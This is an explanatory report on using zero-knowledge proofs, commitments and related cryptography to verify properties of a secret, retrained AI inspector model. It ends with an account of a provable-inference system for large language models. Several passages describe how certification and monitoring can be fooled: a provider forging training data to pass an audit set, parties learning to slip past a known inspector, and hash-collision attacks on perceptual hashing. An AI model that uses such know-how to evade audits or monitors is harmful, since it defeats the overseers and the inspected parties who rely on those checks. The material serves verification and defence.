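# Proving properties of undisclosed AI inspector updates with zero-knowledge proofs

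## What a secret inspector update would have to prove

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about a secret is true while revealing nothing else about the secret. Cryptographers worked out the idea in the 1980s. Its application to machine learning, known as zkML, is much more recent. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers work from June 2017 onward and discusses 27 representative studies. In most of this work, the secret is a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

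One possible use involves AI inspectors, which are AI models that examine a party's records and report only whether that party broke an agreed rule. An operator runs the inspector and retrains it from time to time. If the operator keeps the retrained weights secret from the inspected parties, the update is undisclosed, and those parties need some reason to believe that the new version still meets the specification, the list of properties they agreed every version must have.

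### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Parties who can study an inspector can prepare for it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise a laboratory emissions test and change their performance during it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites this precedent in its case for cryptographic audits of AI systems. Tax authorities keep their selection rules secret, and counsel at the IRS (2019) confirmed that US law does not require disclosure of the standards for picking tax returns to audit. But secrecy does not always help. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who cannot see the current decision rule and so prepare for a weighted average of its past versions. In some settings, the decision-maker then makes more mistakes than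 with an open rule, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old versions. At γ = 0.9, the factor is ten. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the loss of accuracy from hiding a rule the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is always positive. An operator who hides an update always loses the parties' ability to check it, while the benefit of hiding it depends on circumstances.

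That loss decided a court case about SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to link citizens' files across agencies and flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model because citizens could then adjust their conduct. In court it maintained that SyRI was a simple decision tree, built on indicators that an inspectorate had validated. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess whether this description was correct, or whether the safeguards dealt with the risk of bias against, for instance, people with an immigration background. It held the legislation unlawful, in large part because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The government may well have been telling the truth about its decision tree, but it had no way to show this without publishing the tree.

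A hidden inspector can be biased without its operator intending or knowing it. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the US tax authority audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not observe anyone's race. A hidden inspector can also be broken, or reveal more about the records than the parties agreed to.

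### An invented example

The following case is invented. Several AI developers agree to report every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. An inspector model reads each developer's logs and answers "violation" or "no violation". All the developers have a copy of version 1 and know it well, and the operator suspects that some of them have learned to write logs that slip past it. So the operator retrains version 1 into version 2 and keeps the new weights secret. The developers had agreed on a specification with six clauses:

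- (a) only one bit, the verdict, leaves the inspector;
- (b) false alarms on compliant logs stay below 0.1%;
- (c) version 2 agrees with version 1 on 99% of a list of reference cases;
- (d) trivial changes to a log do not flip the verdict;
- (e) training used only agreed data;
- (f) no developer is singled out.

The setting is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI development, separates checking declared computation from searching for undeclared computation. In the report, the first task requires ways to verify that models were trained as claimed and have the required properties. An article in Lawfare describes a tool that might serve a treaty between the United States and China, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the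 right data. The invented inspector checks only declared computation. If a developer keeps a data centre that writes no logs, proofs about version 2 will not reveal it.

### Commitments

Before proving anything about version 2, the operator has to fix which model that is. Otherwise it could prove the six clauses about a well-behaved model and then run a different one. The operator can fix the model with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a secret value without revealing it. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares a commitment to a locked box in which the sender puts a note, handing over the box but keeping the key. The receiver cannot read the note (the hiding property), and the sender can no longer change it (the binding property).

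Their example is the cryptographer Manuel Blum's problem of tossing a coin by telephone. Alice and Bob are divorcing and want to toss for the car, but neither trusts the other to report a toss honestly. Alice picks a random bit, 0 or 1, and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob then tells her a random bit of his own. Alice opens her commitment, and the result is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The commitment has to hide Alice's bit, or Bob could choose his to win, and it has to bind her, or she could change her bit after hearing his.

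The operator would compute the fingerprint from the weights and a fresh random number. Without the random number, anyone could test a guess about the weights by fingerprinting the guess and comparing the two fingerprints. For example, a developer who suspected that version 2 was just version 1 under a new name could check in moments.

No commitment between two parties can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Damgård and Nielsen argue that if even unlimited power cannot reveal the committed value, the same commitment must also open to some other value, which a sender with unlimited power could find. A neural network's fingerprint cannot be binding against unlimited power, because a few dozen bytes cannot be unique to one file of many gigabytes. Binding depends instead on nobody being able to find other weights with the same fingerprint. This weakness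 is tolerable because binding has to hold only while someone relies on the proofs, whereas a developer could store the commitment and attack its hiding years later.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose a prover holds two balls, one red and one green, and wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that they differ. The verifier takes the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

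- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces an honest verifier. A prover who sees the colours answers correctly every time.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover fails, except with negligible probability. With two identical balls the prover can only guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses is one in 1,048,576.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. He knew before each answer whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out the whole list of correct answers himself. He never learns which ball is red.

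Proofs about models need a slightly stronger form of soundness. Since many sets of weights share one fingerprint, the claim that some model with a given fingerprint passes the test could be true of almost any fingerprint. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists "knowledge soundness" among the requirements, which means that if the verifier accepts, the prover must have a secret that makes the statement true. Here the secret is the weights and the random number used to make the published commitment.

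In principle, such proofs can cover a great many statements. In *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation*, Goldreich summarises his result with Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that anyone could check quickly if they had the right evidence. "This committed model gives this answer on this log" qualifies, because a person with the weights could run the model and check the answer. To prove it, the prover rewrites the model's computation as a long series of additions and multiplications and shows that it knows secret values that satisfy them all.

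Two refinements make this practical for a group of developers. The ball game convinces only the person who swapped the balls. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the Fiat–Shamir heuristic replaces the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function (a public scrambling function whose output nobody can control), so the operator can publish one proof that every developer can check separately. Many modern proof systems are also succinct, meaning that proof size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation being proved, so developers don't need the operator's hardware to check a proof.

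### Four kinds of statement

The remaining decision is what to prove. Statements about a neural network fall into four kinds, and a developer would learn quite different things from each.

To prove a statement about one output, the operator would need a proof of inference, which shows that the committed model produced this verdict from this log. In the version Peng and colleagues describe, the input and output are public and the weights are secret. The developer who owns the log can check such a proof directly. The other developers may not see the log, so for them the operator would have to keep it secret as well as the weights, and tie it to a commitment that the log's owner published.

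A claim that the committed model reaches a certain score on a test set covers many runs at once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for language models, gives the general form, in which an accepted proof establishes that a number is the value of a declared objective, such as an error measure, for the committed model on the given data. This is a proof of evaluation, and it establishes a count over a finite list.

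Some properties concern every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has written down. If 40 harmless edits can each be made to a log independently, the log has 2^40 variants, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to run the model on each. The prover instead needs a certificate, a chain of reasoning that covers the whole region and that a computer can check step by step. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) does this for conventional software and hardware. The specification and the certificate are public, and the verifier checks that the certificate holds for the system, which stays secret.

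A proof of training shows that running a declared procedure on committed data produced the committed weights. Under the scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an operator who used an inadmissible training example, skipped an update step or altered the training settings would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proves a weaker claim, that a secret updated model differs from a trusted base model only within a declared class of changes, such as a small total change or changes to only a few weights. This would link version 2 to version 1 but would not show which data produced the difference.

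### Matching the clauses to the statements

| Clause | Kind of statement | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| (a) One bit leaves | One output | The published bit is version 2's answer on this log |
| (b) False alarms below 0.1% | Score | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 compliant test logs draw "violation" |
| (c) Agreement with version 1 | Score | Both versions give the same answer on at least 99% of the reference cases |
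| (d) Trivial changes | All inputs in a region | No edit from an agreed list flips the verdict on a given log |
| (e) Agreed data only | Training | The declared procedure, run on committed data from the agreed pool, produced version 2 |
| (f) Nobody singled out | Score and region, in part | False-alarm rates are similar across developers; changing the name in a log does not change the verdict |

In nearly every row, the right-hand column covers less than the clause does. Clause (a) is the clearest example. A proof can show that the committed model produced the published bit, but it can't show whether the operator's computer also copied the log to a disk. The proof covers only the model's arithmetic, and copying the log depends on the machine and the people around it.

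Clause (c) is the exception because it is about a list. The developers have version 1 and can compute its answers themselves, so the operator need only prove version 2's answers. But on a list of 1,000 cases, the clause allows ten disagreements, and all ten may fall on the same developer. Clause (b) is harder to prove because it isn't limited to a list. The developers care about the false-alarm rate on logs they have yet to write, and a test supports a claim about that rate only if the test logs are a fair sample of those future logs. The sample also has to be large. Ruling out a true rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 compliant logs with no false alarms.

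For clause (d), the parties have to list the changes that count as "trivial", because the proof will cover only those. Reformatting a date is presumably trivial, but moving a decimal point is not.

Clause (e) is in tension with keeping the update secret. If the developers had all the training data and the complete procedure, including its random choices, they could train version 2 themselves. Some of this therefore has to stay hidden. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has an option to conceal which examples the training drew from the permitted pool. The developers would then know that the operator had used only examples from the pool, but not which ones.

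Clause (f) is the worst fit for a proof because "singled out" has no agreed formula. Equal false-alarm rates and indifference to names are both provable in principle, but an inspector that ignores names could still pick out a developer by its file formats or working hours. The tax audits showed a similar problem, since selection without any knowledge of race still produced a large racial gap. The parties can add a test for each such giveaway they think of.

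A sound proof system guarantees only the statement as written. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest model provider who knows the audit data before committing to a model can exploit this limit without breaking the cryptography. The provider can forge training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. One of their models passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

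Adding a proof of honest training would not have stopped them, because they trained the model honestly on data chosen to deceive. Clause (e) gives the developers some protection if they vetted the agreed pool and the operator cannot pick whatever subset suits it. The more direct remedy, which Luck and colleagues build into their protocol, is test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. If the developers hand over their 3,000 compliant logs before the operator has committed to version 2, the operator can truthfully prove the score for clause (b) and still run an inspector that raises a false alarm on the next log it checks.

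## Proofs about secret screening lists and decision rules

Zero-knowledge proofs are easiest to use when the secret is a written rule or a list, because people can say exactly what it means for a decision to follow the rule or for an item to be on the list. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, consider government systems that choose people for tax audits, airport searches and visas. They accept that some selection rules have to stay secret, and point out that even when a rule is published, a traveller whom officers pull aside can't tell whether the rule picked her or an official did so on a whim.

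### Proving that every decision followed the same rule

Their remedy is to prove what they call procedural regularity, which consists of four guarantees:

- The authority applied the same rule in every case.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases it would decide.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs to a case can reproduce the decision.
- If a decision needs random numbers, no interested party controls them.

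For the invented inspector, the operator would publish a commitment to version 2 before any logs arrive, in a place that gives it a reliable date, such as a newspaper. For each log, it would publish the verdict and a commitment to the log, then a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives that verdict on the committed log. A developer who sees the same model commitment in every proof knows that the operator used one model for everybody.

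Commitments are much less useful without proofs, because an authority could publish a random string and call it a commitment, or destroy the key to a real one. Kroll and colleagues note that a court would discover this only when it ordered the authority to open the commitment, and even then it couldn't tell what the authority had been hiding. Requiring a proof for each decision exposes the problem at once, because an authority that doesn't know the contents of the commitment can't produce the proof. A court can still order the authority to open everything later and check that the opened model is the one the authority committed to.

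The early date matters because a corrupt tax authority could otherwise pick its victims, guess what is in their returns and write a rule that catches them. This protection is weaker for the inspector because the operator deals with only a handful of AI developers and has read their old logs, whereas a tax authority knows little about most of the millions of people it deals with. Kroll and colleagues give the example of an audit rule that adds weight for one postal code, one gender and one birth month, which may single out a person without naming anyone. An operator could train a similar bias into version 2, commit to it on time and apply it identically to every log. All the proofs would be valid even though clause (f), that no developer is singled out, would be false.

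### Random choices

Random selection is common in inspections because nobody can prepare for it, but it is also easy to rig. Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department ranks the applicants from each country in random order and takes the required number from the top. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. The first results published for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors. An official who wanted to favour someone could also have rerun the program until that person won, since a computer can try millions of draws in minutes.

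The solution is to compute all the random numbers from one short starting value, called a seed, by a fixed procedure. Anyone who has the seed can then repeat the draw, and a proof can cover it like any other computation. But whoever chooses the seed can control the result. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend combining several values to make the seed, including one from a trusted outside source, one that the authority committed to in advance and something about the case that the authority can't change, such as a social security number. If the program assigns random numbers in sequence, the authority can still look ahead and arrange the cases so that a particular person gets a particular number, so it has to commit to the order of the cases as well.

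Suppose the developers' agreement allows a closer inspection of one training run in every hundred. The parties can pick the run with a larger version of the coin toss by telephone. The developers and the operator each commit to a number from 0 to 99. They then open their commitments and add up the numbers, and the last two digits of the sum identify the run. If at least one of them chose at random and kept the number hidden until everyone had committed, all hundred runs were equally likely to be picked. A developer who opens last can still work out the result first and refuse to open if it is unwelcome, so the agreement needs a penalty for refusing.

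A provably fair draw can still include invented applicants. Kroll and colleagues warn that the State Department could add them to the visa lottery and give their winning places to anyone it liked. Proving that it added none is harder than proving that the draw was fair.

### What procedural regularity leaves out

A rule to audit everyone whose surname begins with M could meet all four guarantees. Procedural regularity concerns only whether the authority applied its rule consistently, and Kroll and colleagues say that this doesn't make the rule a good one. They also show how to add some further properties. To prove that an applicant's gender made no difference, the program can compute the decision twice, once with the gender reversed, and the proof can cover both runs. The operator could do the same with the developer's name in a log. This works because someone has specified what to change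 and what should stay the same.

The method also makes updates visible. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before an election, yet Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used updated, uncertified versions to get new features or bug fixes. If every count came with a proof tied to a published commitment, an uncertified version would show up as a different commitment. The developers would likewise see that the operator had replaced version 2 with version 3, although they wouldn't see what had changed. The operator would have to prove again, for version 3, any properties it had proved for version 2.

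Other researchers have applied these tools to surveillance. *AUDIT* (2018) uses cryptography to make sealed electronic surveillance orders in the US federal courts accountable without alerting the people under investigation. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases in which both the records and the rules they must follow are secret. Its method also prevents the government from back-dating a record, which matters because an early commitment is useless if its owner can forge the date.

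### Apple's secret list

In 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known child sexual abuse images in its iCloud Photos service. A user's phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code that is similar for similar-looking pictures. A cryptographic protocol, a form of private set intersection, would compare the hash with a list of forbidden hashes while hiding the list from users and non-matching photos from Apple. Apple later dropped the plan.

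Many critics feared that a government could have other pictures added to the list without users being able to tell. As a safeguard, Apple proposed to include only hashes that appeared in the databases of child safety organisations under at least two different governments, according to company documents quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork. It would also publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list so that an outside auditor could confirm that the list contained nothing else, though users would have had to trust the auditor.

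*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three protocols that let the public do some of this checking. One proves that outside groups approve the list, another proves that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and the third ensures that users are eventually told about false matches.

#### Approval by outside groups

A fingerprint of a long list usually comes from a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) suggests publishing this root and making every query fail if the database no longer matches it. It also suggests letting third parties audit the contents, though it notes legal barriers to this.

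Groups can approve a list by inspecting it and signing its root, and a phone accepts only lists with enough signatures. If the groups won't show each other their databases, each can sign a commitment to its own, and the operator can prove in zero knowledge that every entry on the final list appears in at least two of the committed databases. A government would then have to corrupt or fool two groups to secretly add a picture.

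The groups that approve a list may not be hard to fool. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* (Teague and Cohney, 2024) cites a report by the Irish police about images they received in 2020 from the main American clearing house for child abuse material. More than 10% of the images were not child abuse material. An approval certificate shows that the groups signed, but its value depends on how carefully they checked what they signed.

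#### Proof that a picture is not on the list

Proving that an item is on a list is easy, because the list's owner can sign each entry in advance. *Primary-Secondary-Resolver Membership Proof*, which deals with the internet's domain name directory, points out that proving absence is harder, because the owner can't sign every missing item in advance. The owner could sort the list and show the two neighbouring entries that the missing item would fall between, but this reveals both entries, and enough queries would reveal the whole list.

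A better method is to scramble the list with a secret key. Suppose the operator turns each forbidden picture's hash into a number, raises that number to a secret power k, and publishes only the results. It also publishes a public number g raised to the same power. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number, which makes it infeasible to recover k from the results. To prove that a lawful picture is not on the list, the operator takes these steps:

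1. It raises the lawful picture's number to the power k and publishes the result.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it used the same k as for g, so it can't substitute a made-up value.
3. Anyone can then look for the result among the published entries. If it isn't there, the picture isn't on the list, because with suitably chosen numbers two different inputs never give the same result.

For example, take remainders after division by 23 and let k be 7. If the forbidden pictures have the numbers 3 and 9, the published list is 2 and 4, since 3^7 leaves a remainder of 2 and 9^7 leaves a remainder of 4. A lawful picture with the number 8 gives 12. The verifier sees that 12 is not on the list and learns nothing about 3 or 9. (With numbers this small, anyone could find k by trial and error.)

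This method can't be open to every picture, because an offender could then submit his own collection and find out which images the authorities know about. Scheffler and colleagues' protocol is for particular lawful content, so somebody has to decide which pictures qualify.

The public also has to know which pictures to ask about. Teague and Cohney illustrate this with the Australian police raid on the broadcaster ABC, which had published leaked material about alleged war crimes in Afghanistan. The police wanted to identify the source, and adding the leaked images to a secret list could have led them to whoever held copies. An outsider who had never seen the images couldn't have asked whether they were on the list.

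If a system also accepts near matches to catch similar pictures, proving that one exact hash is absent isn't enough. Teague and Cohney say it is hard to prove the absence of every close hash. Proving each absence separately is infeasible, because a 96-bit hash has almost 65 million others that differ from it in five bits or fewer, and about 13 trillion that differ in ten or fewer.

#### Telling users about false matches

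A false match occurs when a lawful picture has the same hash as a forbidden one, or a hash close enough to count as a match. This can happen by accident, but Teague and Cohney describe how an attacker could arrange it. The attacker makes a terrorist image with the same hash as the famous photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing, then makes sure the authorities find it and add it to their list. The system then flags everyone who shares the photograph. If someone thinks to ask for an absence proof for that photograph, the operator can't produce one, which reveals the problem. Otherwise, the first sign is a match on an innocent person's phone, which only the operator sees.

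Scheffler and colleagues' third protocol lets users eventually learn of false matches. Immediate notice of every match would let offenders test pictures against the list, but without any notice the operator could hide its mistakes. Inspected parties could reasonably ask for the same delayed notice from an AI inspector, particularly if its verdicts went to an enforcement body first. But someone has to decide that a match was false. For a photograph this usually means looking at it, whereas a disputed verdict on a training log may need a long investigation.

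#### Costs and updates

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing hash-matching systems. The power-of-k method gives an idea of how small such proofs can be. With standard elliptic-curve cryptography, the operator's answer and its proof total about 100 bytes, however long the list is. *Curve Trees* gives measurements for the reverse problem, in which the list is public and the prover hides which entry it means. For a list of 2^40 entries, about a trillion, the proof is 2.9 kilobytes. An ordinary laptop needs two seconds to produce it and 40 milliseconds to check it.

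Updating a list is also fairly simple. A new list has a new root, so the outside groups have to sign again. In the power-of-k method, if the operator keeps the same key, old entries look the same as before and the public can count the new ones. Anyone who has the scrambled value of a lawful picture can also look for it in the new list without another proof. If the operator chooses a new key, it hides how much has changed but has to prove every absence again. Teague and Cohney's diagram of such a system includes a public log of the list's versions, so that anyone can check that all users have the same one.

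Scheffler and colleagues divide the criticisms of hash matching into distrust of the list and distrust of the software that uses it. They conclude that technology alone can't fully resolve either.

### When the list becomes a neural network

*Do You See What I See?* (2022) notes that matching considers only content already in the reference database, which makes its decisions fairly easy to explain. With exact matching, a list of a million hashes flags those million hashes and nothing else. Proving the list's length therefore limits how many hashes the system can flag across all possible inputs. Proving the number of weights in a network sets no such limit, because a network with a million weights might flag half of all possible logs, or none.

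Outside approval also gives much less assurance for a network than for a list. A child protection group can examine each picture behind a list and reject the ones that don't belong, but it can't check a network's weights this way because no single weight is right or wrong. A group with access to version 2 could run it on test logs and sign the commitment if it liked the results, but it would be vouching only for the model's behaviour on those logs. Updates are also harder to vouch for, because adding a hash to a list changes the result for that hash alone, while retraining can alter any of the network's weights and therefore its verdict on any log.

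Apple's system already used a neural network to compute the perceptual hashes, and researchers attacked that step. Teague and Cohney cite work on changing a picture's hash without visibly changing the picture, and on giving two different pictures the same hash. They conclude that the matching protocol has very strong security guarantees but its input data does not. A proof that a hash is absent from the list remains correct under these attacks because it does not cover the step from picture to hash.

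The closest thing to an absence proof for version 2 would be a proof that it returns "no violation" on a particular log. The operator can give such a proof, but it covers only that log, and changing one line could change the verdict. The list of reference cases in clause (c) is a collection of such facts. As with the secret list, unlimited questions would defeat the purpose of keeping version 2 secret, because a developer who could get a verdict on any draft log would soon learn what version 2 lets through.

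Procedural regularity carries over better to neural networks. The operator can commit to a network as easily as to a written rule and prove that it used the same one every time. An auditor can compare the visa lottery's software with a statute, but Kroll and colleagues point out that a machine-learned rule has no such text, so policymakers have to decide which properties they want before anyone can certify them. The proofs also become much larger. A visa lottery mostly sorts a list, while one answer from a large network can take billions of multiplications, and the proof for each verdict has to cover all of them.

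## FlashProve: proving that a verdict came from the committed model

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs for a language model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a customer who sends a question to a hosted model can't check whether the answer came from the model the developer names, a cheaper one substituted by a routing service, or an attacker who tampered with the text. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The developers in the invented example have the same problem with version 2, since the word "violation" alone doesn't show which model wrote it.

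### From floating point to integers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through dozens of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the lists by large grids of weights, called matrices, with some simpler functions in between. The model then outputs a score for every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score.

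Models normally do this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. On a graphics processor (GPU), the order can depend on how many requests the machine is handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that hosted models therefore give varying answers even with greedy decoding, which in theory should always give the same one.

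A proof needs a function with one right answer for each input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that changing one token also changes every later token, so an approximately correct computation isn't good enough. The usual solution is a quantised model, which computes with integers. If the step size is 0.05, a weight of 0.37 becomes the integer 7, because 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 is the nearest multiple. The designers also fix every rounding rule, so that anyone who runs the integer model on the same text gets exactly the same result.

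The proof system then does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p, just as the secret-list method used remainders after division by 23. With p = 23, the numbers 30 and 7 have the same remainder, so a prover could pass off a sum of 30 as 7. To prevent this, the system has to guarantee that no number in the computation gets large enough to wrap around. Solberg's own system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 537 million, a quarter of that. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which allows much larger sums.

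### A random test for matrix products

Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, lets the developers check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication or having access to the secret weights in one of the matrices. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, repeating it would take about 69 billion multiplications.

Take a tiny layer in which the input matrix is [[1,2],[3,4]] and the weight matrix is [[5,6],[7,8]]. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]]. The test goes like this:

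1. Once the prover has fixed its answer, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3.
2. The first number merges the two rows of the input into one. The first row gets the factor 1 − 2 = −1 and the second row gets the factor 2, so the merged row is −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6).
3. The second number merges the two columns of the weights in the same way, with the factors 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The merged column is −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10).
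4. Merging the rows of the claimed product gives (67, 78), and merging its columns then gives −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100. If the product is right, the merged row times the merged column must also be 100. It is, because 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

In a real layer, the sum in the last step has thousands of terms and half the numbers in them are secret, so the prover has to convince the verifier that the total is 100 without the verifier adding it up. The prover draws a straight line through the row's values, 5 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1, which gives 5 + x. The same step for the column gives 8 + 2x. The prover then sends the product of the two lines, 40 + 18x + 2x². The verifier checks that the product's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks another random number, say 4, and the product formula gives 40 + 72 + 32 = 144. At x = 4, the two lines equal 9 and 16, which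 also multiply to 144, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the last entry of the product is 51 instead of 50. With the same random numbers, the claimed product merges to 106. The prover has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, which the true formula's values don't. It might try 43 + 18x + 2x², which passes the first check because 43 + 63 = 106. But at x = 4 this formula gives 147, while the lines still give 9 × 16 = 144, so the verifier rejects the claim.

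A cleverer prover could send a false formula that agrees with the true one at some value of x. Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two values, so the verifier would have to pick one of those for the cheat to work. The error would also have vanished if either of the first two random numbers had been 0. Solberg's system draws these numbers from a set of about 2^124, so the chance of either happening is negligible.

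The prover must fix its answer before the random numbers are chosen. A prover who knew in advance that they would be 2 and 3 could claim the product [[16,22],[43,51]], which has two wrong entries but still merges to 100. In a published proof, the Fiat–Shamir hash must therefore cover everything the prover has already fixed.

Longer sums need more rounds, but each random number halves the list of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes only 12. At the end, the verifier still needs only two numbers, like the 9 and the 16 above. The 9 is a mixture of the numbers that entered the layer, so it is a claim about the previous layer's output, and the prover proves that claim in the same way. The prover repeats this for each earlier layer, back to the text, which the verifier has. The 16 has to come from the committed weights.

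杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that one FlashProve inference involves about 2,000 sumcheck sub-protocols. 杨 does not say which of them handle matrix products, so the calculation above illustrates the standard sumcheck reduction, and FlashProve's own reduction for matrix products may differ in detail.

### Lookup tables for the other functions

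Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a network also contains functions that aren't made of these, such as replacing negative numbers with zero or turning scores into percentages. Since the inputs are now integers in a limited range, the designers can write each such function as a table. For inputs from −2 to 2, "replace negative numbers with zero" has the rows (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The prover must show that every input-output pair it used is a row of the table. A prover that turned −2 into 2 would need the pair (−2, 2), which isn't in the table.

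Checking the pairs one at a time would be slow, so Solberg uses LogUp, which checks them all at once by adding fractions. Suppose the network used the row (1, 1) once and the row (2, 2) twice. The prover commits to the pairs and to how often it used each row. A random number, say 10, is then used to turn each pair into a single code, the input plus 10 times the output, which gives 11, 22 and 22. The verifier picks another random number, say 33, and each use of a pair contributes the fraction 1/(33 − code). The three uses add up to 1/22 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 5/22. Counting the table's fourth row once and its fifth row twice gives the same total.

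If the prover replaces (1, 1) with the false pair (−2, 2), the pair's code is 18 and the uses add up to 1/15 + 2/11 = 41/165, which no longer matches 5/22. Choosing other counts wouldn't help, because the prover had to commit to them before it knew the random numbers.

Remainders also allow a second way to cheat. If a prover used the same false pair exactly p times, its fractions would add up to p times the same number. That sum leaves a remainder of zero, so the false pair would not affect the total. This could happen in practice in Solberg's system, because a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times his p. He therefore splits the lookups into chunks smaller than p. FlashProve also uses tables for its non-linear functions.

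### Tying the arithmetic to the committed weights

The 16 in the matrix test was a mixture of all four weights. If the prover could choose this number freely, it could make the false product pass the test by picking a number that gives 147 when multiplied by 9. Such a number always exists in remainder arithmetic. An ordinary fingerprint of the weights doesn't prevent this, because the verifier would need to see every weight to check the 16 against it.

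FlashProve encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, then builds a Merkle tree over the result. The code treats a list of numbers as points on a curve and adds more points from the same curve. For the list 5, 7, the curve is a straight line, and the next two points are 9 and 11. Changing the 7 to 8 changes those points to 11 and 14. A small change to the list therefore alters most of the encoding, and a verifier who checks enough random positions will almost certainly notice. Without the encoding, the same checks would have hardly any chance of finding one altered weight among 400 billion.

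Every number the verifier sees reveals something about the weights. The 16 gives one equation in four unknowns, and four independent equations would determine all four weights. Solberg's system doesn't hide these numbers. Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and intends it for models with public weights. FlashProve masks the numbers with random values so that they reveal nothing.

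According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the commitment uses hash functions and no elliptic curves, and Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers. Quantum resistance would help against a developer who stored the commitment to attack it later.

### FlashProve's measurements

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta makes available for download. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only part of the network. According to Solberg, a token uses 16.15 billion of the model's 400.7 billion parameters. The team used a third party's 4-bit release, so each weight has only 16 possible levels.

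The provider first computes the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. Customers download 6.5 MB to check proofs against it. The provider then proves requests in batches, after the model has answered them. The prover needs one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and between 260 and 290 GB of ordinary memory. By Yang's account, the weights take up 232 GB. They don't fit in the GPU's 80 GB, so the prover sends them through in pieces.

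Razzaq gives the speeds from the project's performance guide. The times for batches of 1 and 64 in this table follow from those speeds, assuming that every request has the full 1,024 tokens:

| Requests in a batch | Tokens proved per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 to 226 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 64 | 123.31 | 9 minutes | 8 seconds |

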